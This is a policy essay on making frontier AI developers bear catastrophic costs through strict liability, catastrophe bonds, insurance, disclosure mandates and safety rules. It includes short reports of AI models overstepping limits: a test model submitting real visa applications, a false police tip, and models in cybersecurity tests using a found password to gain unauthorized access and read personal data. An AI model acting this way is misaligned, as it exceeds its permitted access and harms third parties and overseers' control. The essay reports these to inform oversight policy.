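There is no loss record for calculating the bonds' price. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the invested money a year. To compensate investors for the uncertainty, they add four to six times that amount, compared with roughly two to five times for past catastrophe bonds. The coupon comes to 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil expect the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

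Proponents argue that if nobody bought the bonds, it would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand what would trigger a loss, or because a disaster that cost them the money they had put into the bonds would probably also hurt their AI shares.

The developer doesn't lose the money in the bond, so its incentive to be careful depends on the coupon it pays. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, based on safety assessments by organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. In the $20 billion example, suppose the $1 billion firm needs $4 billion of cover and the coupon is five times the expected loss, the low end of their pricing formula.

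| Who provides the $4 billion | Safety spending a year | Yearly chance of accident | Yearly cost of the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, in new cash | $18.3 million | 0.4% | $160 million |
| Surety, same fee however careful the firm is | $0 | 1% | $40 million |
| Surety, fee follows care | $18.3 million | 0.4% | $16 million |
| Investors, same coupon however careful the firm is | $0 | 1% | $200 million |
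| Investors, coupon follows care | $47.0 million | 0.095% | $19 million |

The surety in this table charges its expected payout and recovers nothing from the firm. The investors charge five times their expected payout, so a firm that cuts the risk saves five times the reduction in expected payout on its coupon. With its own $1 billion also at risk, the firm has the same incentives as one with $21 billion at stake, which is slightly more than the harm. An expensive catastrophe bond can therefore encourage more care than a cheap one, but only if the index measures the danger accurately. If the index missed the important dangers, the firm's incentives would be close to those in the row where every firm pays the same coupon.

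According to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that works on measuring AI risk. He might therefore gain from a market that needs such measurements.

### Bonds with a trigger the developer chooses

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, apply the idea to the failures of current AI systems. Their examples include a model that exploits a loophole in its instructions and one that keeps giving confident but wrong answers. They doubt that a regulator could list every way a model might misbehave, so they would have each developer write its own trigger. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

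They support this with a model of a cautious investor. A safe investment returns r for each dollar. The AI bond returns R, or nothing if the trigger occurs, which the investor believes has probability q. If a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, the two investments are equally attractive when

(1 − q)·(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Investors require a higher return R when q, the chance they assign to a very bad outcome, is higher, so a developer that convinces them its model is safer can raise money more cheaply. Disclosure also helps, since investors who understand a system better usually think a very bad outcome is less likely. If q rises above e^(−ar), no return is high enough to attract them.

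The equation also implies that investors should accept a lower return when a trigger is narrow, because they lose their money less often, which lowers q. Papyshev and colleagues instead expect investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is vague or too narrow. A weakness of the proposal is therefore that the developer and the investors both benefit from a narrow trigger, even though the bond then almost never pays the victims. Auditors could correct this if they rated how well the bond protected victims and the law required a minimum rating.

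The model also leaves out how the developer decides how much to spend on safety. It shows that investors reward a developer they believe is safe, and a developer can sometimes strengthen that belief more cheaply by preparing for the audit than by fixing its model.

### Designing a bond for a model nobody can recall

No developer could post a bond equal to the worst credible harm from the largest AI disasters. At four percentage points, a $16 trillion bond would cost $640 billion a year. The regulator has to set a smaller bond, but it can still base the amount on estimates of the harm. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points to the American terrorism insurance programme, which collects data from insurers each year in an exercise that combines war-gaming with underwriting. An AI regulator could give developers, insurers and independent experts the same scenarios, such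 as an attack on the power grid using a stolen model, and ask each to estimate the damage. If it set the bond near the higher estimates, developers would have a reason to pay for research that narrowed the range.

For a rich developer, a bond mainly protects victims against other creditors. In the earlier example of a bankrupt developer, victims had to share its assets with suppliers and received less than half of the $20 billion they were owed. If the developer had put the full $20 billion in escrow, they would have received all of it. The escrow would cost the developer about $800 million a year, or 4% of the sum. A law that ranked accident victims ahead of suppliers would protect them just as well in this case without tying up cash.

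A startup that wants to publish a model's weights may be unable to post a large bond. It could instead sell access to the model on its own computers, where it can fix faults and switch the model off. Requiring a smaller bond for that option would encourage safer releases without forcing the company to close.

The condition for forfeiting the bond is harder to write, because victims of a modified copy might never prove which model harmed them. The bond can avoid some of this difficulty by making the developer forfeit part of the money for earlier events that are easier to verify, such as the theft of the model's weights. This would give the developer a reason to hide a theft, so hiding one should cost it much more than reporting it.

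A regulator can return a well bond once the owner has plugged the well. If a model never left the developer's computers, the regulator could return its bond a few years after the developer deletes it, which leaves time for late claims. Nothing equivalent can be done with published weights. The ARCH Act's five-year limit on liability for them would be a convenient but arbitrary refund date. If tying up the money costs the developer four percentage points a year, holding it indefinitely would cost the bond's full value every 25 years.

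A better compromise is to return the money in stages as the danger falls, for example when software companies have fixed the weaknesses that the model could exploit. Regulators should be careful about refunding a bond on the grounds that newer public models offer criminals the same help. A developer could then recover its money because a rival had released something equally dangerous.

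## Disclosure of hazards and incidents

A regulator that knows too little about a hazard to set a premium or a bond can still require firms to disclose what they know, for example by publishing test results or reporting incidents to an agency. American legislators have already imposed such duties on frontier AI developers, while strict liability, compulsory insurance and bonds for these developers remain proposals.

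### What disclosure can change

Regulators can use incident reports to measure a danger when disasters are too rare to count. In the earlier example of punitive damages, a firm that took efficient care averaged one near miss every two years, and a firm ten times as dangerous averaged five a year. Suppose a regulator investigates any firm with five or more near misses in two years. It would wrongly investigate the careful firm about 0.4% of the time and overlook the dangerous one about 3% of the time. If it could count only disasters, it would need centuries of records to tell the two firms apart. But if the dangerous firm reported only one near miss in ten, the two firms would look the same.

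Disclosure can also warn the people at risk. If TEPCO had published its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in 2008, nearby towns could have pressed for better defences, and hospitals could have planned for an evacuation.

Published safety research can also help victims in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a cheap and effective safeguard may raise the standard of care for its rivals. The paper also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which suggest that good safety records can reduce a firm's liability and make insurance easier to get.

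The effect of a published hazard study on a firm's safety spending depends on how much of the harm the firm could pay for. Suppose everyone in the $20 billion example believes that the starting chance of an accident is 0.1% a year, and a published study then shows that it is 1%. A firm that can pay for all the harm raises its safety spending from zero to $46.1 million a year, while a firm with $1 billion still spends nothing.

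Disclosure does affect the $1 billion firm if it must carry $10 billion of insurance with a premium that depends on its level of care. While the insurer believes the 0.1% figure, it charges $10 million a year, and the firm has no reason to spend anything on safety. After the study is disclosed, the firm spends $34.1 million a year on safety to keep its premium down. The insurance gives a firm that could not pay for the full harm a reason to act on evidence of danger, and the insurer uses the disclosed evidence to set the premium.

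### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known test of compulsory disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release each year, but the program does not limit the amounts.

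Reported releases fell by roughly 45% in the first decade. James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies on the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the government first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell the most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Some of the fall in reported releases was probably not real. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in the method of estimation can look like a cut in pollution. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, and for some chemicals the readings showed no similar fall.

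In many large sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The numbers that factories reported for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some factories reported inaccurately.

Lori Bennear estimated that reporting thresholds could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in chemical releases in Massachusetts. A factory that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical does not have to report it, so a small reduction in use can remove all of the factory's releases of that chemical from the register. Congress also tightened the air pollution laws in 1990, so disclosure cannot account for all of the remaining decline.

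The register probably reduced pollution, though nobody knows by how much. Reporting in pounds let journalists and investors rank the factories, and the air monitors let researchers check the reports independently. AI developers have no common unit for reporting danger, and outsiders cannot monitor what a model does inside the company.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In their 2012 article *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell show that a duty to disclose can lead firms to test less, because a firm has no results to disclose from a test it never ran.

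Suppose a safety test costs a developer $5 million and is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Publishing a good result adds $20 million in profit by reassuring customers, and publishing a bad one reduces profit by $20 million. If the developer can withhold a bad result, the test brings in $10 million on average, so it is worth running. If the developer must publish the result either way, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and it saves $5 million by not testing.

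Under a voluntary disclosure rule, customers never find out about the fault, but the developer does and may fix it. This advantage shrinks if customers learn to treat silence as a bad sign.

Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, a duty to publish test results has no effect on whether a firm tests. Customers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm, so a bad result doesn't drive them away. Under negligence, the duty discourages testing. It would also do so under strict liability if the firm could not pay for the harm, because customers would then have reason to worry about the danger.

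One remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. The developer then pays the $5 million regardless of what it expects to find. American law does this for drugs and pesticides. But a regulator has to know which tests to require, and a fixed list of AI tests might be out of date within a year.

Independent evaluators can run tests that a developer would rather avoid, but they may go easy on a client who pays them, as the rating agencies did with CDOs. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

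The American government is moving towards outside audits of AI developers without clearly ensuring that the auditors are independent. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one. The draft SAFE AI Act in the House of Representatives would avoid this by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

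A regulator can also protect firms that report their own incidents. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially through a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

In November, the Super Intelligence Force similarly advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents voluntarily, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. This could bring to light incidents that companies would otherwise hide. If the protection extended to victims' lawsuits, though, a developer could cause harm, report it and leave the victims to pay. Agencies should therefore waive only their own penalties, and only for incidents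 that the company reports promptly.

### The rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) justifies compulsory reporting by stating that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave the public exposed. Some contributors to that study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

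SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they will take further precautions. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also lists requirements to report on each new frontier model and to assess the risks of internal model use every three months, as well as a ban on lying about catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents.

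New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same design but a shorter deadline. Illinois has also passed a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper presents transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

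The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to meet them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign still has to comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | Super Intelligence Force |
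|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers disclose | Safety framework, model reports, internal risk assessments, critical safety incidents | Safety framework, safety incidents | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | Incidents involving their models |
| To whom | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents | The public, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | The government, those affected and the public |
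| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | "Immediately" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher | Not specified |

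The penalties differ greatly. The maximum European penalty for a company with $30 billion in annual sales is $900 million. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earns $1 million in about 16 minutes.

California can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. That makes a published promise enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. The state would have a harder time proving that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to pause work when a model passes a particular test.

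### Anthropic's 20 visa applications

In 2026, Anthropic was testing a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

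Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the applications on October 8, more than four months after the first one. Nobody had processed the applications. The reporting delay matters because most deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report longer after an incident than one that watches its models closely.

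SB 53 might not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. False visa applications probably do not qualify, and the break-in at Hugging Face might not either. California's system may therefore leave out many of the near misses that would help measure the danger.

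The Super Intelligence Force's demand is much broader and applies to all AI companies. Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls notification "not optional". A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary recommendations for handling incidents.

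The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide, in consultation with developers, which models and incidents the requirement covers.

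Penalties for hiding an incident also have to rise with the cost of admitting one. Suppose a court charges the $1 billion firm $38 million for each near miss, as in the earlier example, and regulators discover one hidden incident in five. On average, the firm saves money by hiding incidents unless the extra fine for concealment exceeds $152 million.

Victims' reports can provide a check on developers' reports. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has discussed getting critical industries to report attacks that use AI. Suppose developers report 30 incidents and victims report 20, with 10 on both lists. The developers have reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If that rate holds for all incidents, the true total is about 60, and about 20 appear on neither list. The true total could be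 higher, because developers may tend to miss the same incidents that victims fail to notice.

### Anthropic's prospectus as a warning to the public

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the main risks to their money. Anthropic's S-1 filing is an unusually hard test of this kind of disclosure. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

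The length of a company's risk factors is weak evidence of candour, because warnings also protect the company. Investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over a serious misstatement or omission without proving that the company was careless, so companies have reason to list every danger. This strict liability protects shareholders better than most accident victims. Companies also have to word their risk factors carefully, because the federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

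Parts of Anthropic's SEC filing are specific. Mills reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes an admission that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

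Other parts are vague. One passage says that "concerns have been raised" about catastrophic or existential risks to humanity but gives no probability, although Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

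In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes the more basic objection that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and does not count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and uses his own register of 103 AI risks to show what the filing leaves out. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people as suspects, have little to do with Anthropic, and a company cannot usefully account for harm done by other organizations' software.

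His main point still holds, because even perfectly informed investors would price in only their own losses. In the earlier example of a $16 trillion disaster, a well-informed buyer of the developer's shares would allow for only the owners' $15 billion of the $160 billion expected yearly loss. The rest would not affect the share price, however fully the company disclosed it. Regulators also do not vouch for what the company writes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states, as American prospectuses must, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

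Anthropic discloses more about its own mistakes in its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report describes one episode in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. An insurer could use these disclosures to ask how long the agents ran and what the company has changed since.

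### Signs of empty disclosure

A long document can satisfy a disclosure rule without helping anyone judge the danger. Readers can compare such a document with the right-hand column below.

| | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "Our models could cause significant harm" | A range for the chance and size of a named accident, with the reasons for it |
| Thresholds | "We will apply appropriate safeguards" | The test result at which the company will stop, and who decides |
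| Near misses | "Safeguards may fail" | Dates, causes and how long each incident went unnoticed |
| Tests | Only the tests the model passed | Failed, cancelled and missing tests as well |
| Who pays | Costs to the company | The harm left to others after the company has paid all it can |

Numbers can mislead when the evidence is thin, and a company may fairly say that it cannot give a single probability for a new hazard. It can still give a range, explain what would change it, and publish the test results behind it. If a company gives its insurer a number that it leaves out of its public report, the regulator should ask why.

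Some information should stay confidential. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could teach a criminal to do the same. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect public safety, trade secrets and national security. Developers who do so should give the full version to a regulator or evaluator with the expertise to judge it, and state in the public version what kind of information is missing.

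A low number of reported incidents is not proof of safety. Two developers with similar models and amounts of testing should find roughly similar numbers of problems. If one reports 30 incidents in a year and the other reports none, the second may not be looking for them, so an evaluator should examine its monitoring first.

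## Harms too large to pay for: combining financial tools with safety rules

Strict liability, insurance and bonds all depend on someone having enough money to cover the harm. Suppose an engineered virus did $16 trillion of harm. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion gave up all its assets, and American property and casualty insurers paid out their entire combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, victims would still receive only 16% of their losses. The state would have to raise the other $13.4 trillion from people who had just lived through the disaster.

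Insurance moves money from people who had no accident to people who did, so it fails when nearly everyone is a victim. It also cannot help people who die. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to compensate and no court to order payment. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would weigh only their own lives when deciding how careful to be.

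Past losses are also a poor guide to how much money is enough. In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) explain that the worst disaster of a given type can easily be three or even ten times as bad as the second worst. The deadliest terrorist attack in the United States before September 11, 2001, killed 168 people, and the attacks that day killed nearly 3,000.

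### Shavell's four tests

A legislature can also tell firms directly what precautions to take. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), Shavell names four things that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

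Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than the government. AI developers know far more than governments about their own models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a shortage of technical expertise in government, and think the main task of regulation may for now be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. But a government may know more than any developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and it can compare test results from several companies. These differences in knowledge favour using liability for everyday engineering decisions and giving the government a role in collecting evidence.

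Developers' ability to pay for the harm they cause is a reason to use liability for ordinary harms by rich developers, and safety rules for catastrophes and for startups that could not pay for even a moderate accident.

The chance that a firm will escape a lawsuit is another reason to use safety rules. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, notes that liability makes use of what victims know, which helps when they can see how the harm happened. But someone who loses his savings to an AI-written scam usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

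Inspections cost money every year, while liability costs money only when somebody sues. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Regulators would have few firms to inspect, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If inspections cost $20 million a year for each of ten developers, the total would be $200 million, which equals the yearly expected harm from one firm that takes no care in the $20 billion example.

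### Using a rule and liability together

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers combining liability with regulation. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the harm varies across firms and has to set one standard for all of them.

Suppose two firms have the same accident probabilities as in the $20 billion example, but one could cause $4 billion of harm and the other $36 billion, so the average is still $20 billion. Both can pay, but victims win compensation only half the time.

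| Policy | Safety spending, $4 billion danger | Safety spending, $36 billion danger | Average yearly cost to society per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0 | $43.9 million | $62.0 million |
| One rule for both, no liability | $46.1 million | $46.1 million | $66.1 million |
| Rule and liability | $13.9 million | $43.9 million | $58.9 million |
| Efficient care | $13.9 million | $57.8 million | $55.8 million |

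A regulator working alone makes the safer firm spend too much and the more dangerous firm too little. If liability also applies, the regulator can lower the standard to $13.9 million, because the more dangerous firm will exceed it anyway.

But if the firms have only $5 billion each, liability would lead the dangerous firm to spend just $4.5 million. The best policy is then the $46.1 million rule, and adding liability to it makes no firm more careful. Rules therefore matter most for startups, and for rich developers whose worst accident would far exceed their assets.

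Shavell also considers a danger that the regulator understands better than firms do. If firms underestimate it, a rule can correct their mistake, whereas liability could not do this for BP or TEPCO. But a regulator can misjudge the danger too, so for a poorly characterized hazard, rules about which tests to run and which results must stop a release are safer than rules about how much to spend.

### Viscusi and Zeckhauser's two tiers

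After the Gulf spill, Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed a scheme that charges a firm in advance for possible harm too large for it to pay for.

In the first tier, the oil company that holds the lease is strictly liable for all the direct damage, with no cap. It may drill only if it proves it could pay a large sum from its assets, insurance and contracts with partners. The suggested sum for deepwater drilling in the Gulf is $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up. For other activities, it is the highest past loss, or an amount that losses have only a 1% chance of exceeding within ten years.

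In the second tier, the company pays the government a yearly charge for the harm it could not cover. If a well has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a spill above $20 billion, and such a spill would cost $50 billion on average, the charge is

(1/1,000) × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million a year

In the $20 billion example, a firm that had proved it could pay $5 billion would owe a charge on the other $15 billion. If the charge varied with the firm's level of care, the firm would spend the efficient $46.1 million on safety and pay a charge of $15 million a year. If the charge were fixed, the firm would spend only $18.3 million on safety.

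The charge can influence a firm that could never pay the full damages, but its size depends on the probability of the harm. For the developer worth $1.5 trillion that might cause $16 trillion of harm, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 gives a charge of $145 million on the uncovered $14.5 trillion. A chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a charge of $14.5 billion, more than two fifths of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that errors are more likely in the second tier, which is why they rely mainly on liability. They also warn that government funds of this kind tend to collect too little because officials neglect the largest losses.

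A further problem is that nobody agrees on what extinction would cost. Viscusi and Zeckhauser reject the idea that any loss is infinitely bad, since people risk their lives by driving to recreational events. Their argument is reasonable for risks people choose for themselves, but less persuasive when a company chooses the risk for everyone else.

The scheme's abolition of punitive damages would not suit AI. The scheme would abolish them for oil spills because a large spill is always noticed and traced, but a criminal's use of a copied model may not be. A legislature could instead raise the second-tier charge to cover harm that victims will never trace. Shavell (2011) supports that design in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finding that the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for suits that nobody brings.

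### Licensing, insurance and peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear plants face three kinds of scrutiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects them, insurers price their liability, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experts from across the industry to review their operations. Utilities created INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reasoning that another accident could ruin them all.

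INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. It monitors operating data, visits each plant periodically and passes on lessons from other plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The three systems also rely on one another. Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and a former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

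NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's unusual arrangement, in which the utilities oversee the institute but gave it the authority to put pressure on any of them. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, reports that risk at representative plants fell by a factor of three to seven, based on the NRC's own models. Regulation and equipment improved over the same period, so these figures cannot show how much of the reduction came from INPO.

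The commentator Devanney objects that INPO belongs to plant owners rather than insurers, has no competitor, and charges dues about as large as a plant's liability premium. In his view, nothing makes INPO weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit.

Newcomers are also less willing to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. A startup outside INPO could get less scrutiny from both it and the NRC.

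AI developers could set up a similar institute, since a disaster at one company might bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete for customers and guard their methods closely, while utilities in different regions rarely compete, so a government that wanted peer inspection to work should make membership a condition of a licence.

### Which tool closes which route

In the table below, "closes" means a well-designed version of the tool can stop the firm from shifting costs by that route. "Bypasses" means the tool can prevent the harm but does not make the firm bear its cost.

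| Route | Strict liability | Insurance | Bond | Disclosure | Charge on uncovered risk | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few assets | No effect | Closes, up to the limit | Closes, up to the amount | No effect | Helps | Bypasses |
| Liability cap | Closes, if the law removes the cap | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps | Bypasses |
| Harm victims cannot prove | Helps | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Bypasses |
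| Contracts | Closes, if the law cancels indemnities | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Bypasses |
| Expected rescue | No effect | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps | Bypasses |
| Missing tests | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | No effect | Closes |

None of these tools stops firms from passing losses to the state through a rescue. Insurance and bonds make a rescue less necessary, but a legislature would also have to require that shareholders and lenders lose their money before the state pays anything.

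Several tools fail without a partner.

| Pair | What goes wrong if one is missing |
|---|---|
| Strict liability and insurance | A poor firm ignores damages it cannot pay, and an insurer owes nothing if its customer is not liable |
| Insurance and disclosure | The insurer cannot price the risk, and an uninsured poor firm has no reason to act on bad news |
| Disclosure and compulsory tests | Firms avoid tests whose results they would have to publish |
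| Charge and disclosure | The government has no evidence for setting the charge |
| Safety rules and strict liability | Rich firms stop at the legal minimum, and poor firms ignore liability |

### An order for introducing them

A legislator could start with the tools that need the least knowledge about the hazard.

1. Require tests and incident reports, and let an agency pause a model that fails a specified test. No one needs to know the probability of a disaster to do this, and state disclosure laws already cover part of it.
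2. Impose strict liability for named catastrophes, without a cap, and extend it to parent companies that control a developer. Insurers need to know the liability rule before they can write a policy.
3. Require proof of ability to pay, starting near the few hundred million dollars that insurers might offer and raising the amount every year. Developers that publish weights should post bonds or buy cover for later years.
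4. Charge for the uncovered risk once tests, incident reports and insurers' prices give the government something to base an estimate on.
5. Make peer inspection a licence condition when there are enough qualified inspectors.

The first step also requires defining which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing instead of the computing used to train a particular model. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a vetoed California bill. A spending test is harder to evade, but it would miss a small startup that cheaply modifies a powerful open-weight model, so the agency would need a separate way to cover such companies.

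As a first step, Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed a moratorium on new deepwater drilling until Congress adopted their scheme, with exemptions for companies that already met its conditions. A moratorium gives firms a reason to want the law passed quickly, but it also delays useful projects. It makes more sense if a legislator thinks a catastrophe could happen before the other steps are in place. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also advise acting before an accident, because afterwards it is clear who has money at stake, and those people will fight over the terms.

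### Liability, licensing and the fear of crowding out

Treasury Secretary Bessent and former White House adviser Sacks want to rely on liability instead of new rules. Sacks opposes an approval system for models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Bessent has told AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Bessent worries that government involvement could shield them from lawsuits.

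Viscusi and Zeckhauser make the best arguments for this side. Regulators tend to write rules for past problems, and they cannot match the salaries of the engineers they supervise. Their fines are also small. The Interior Department collected only about $2.1 million in offshore drilling penalties in 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon spill. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser also want continued safety standards, a charge on the remaining risk, and proof that a company can pay $20 billion. Existing American liability law requires none of these from AI developers. Constantin compares Sacks's position with Europe's new product liability rules, but the European Union has those rules alongside the AI Act, not in place of it.

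Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using that as an argument against regulation.

Others want the government to check models before release. The Senate's draft bill would let the government block certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory government standards and a clear procedure for pausing dangerous models. It argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It also argues that the administration in effect created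 a licensing system in June, when it restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to delay another. Written rules would at least let companies know what they have to do.

The main objection to licensing is that an agency without enough experts might approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones. An approval could also persuade a court that the developer was careful.

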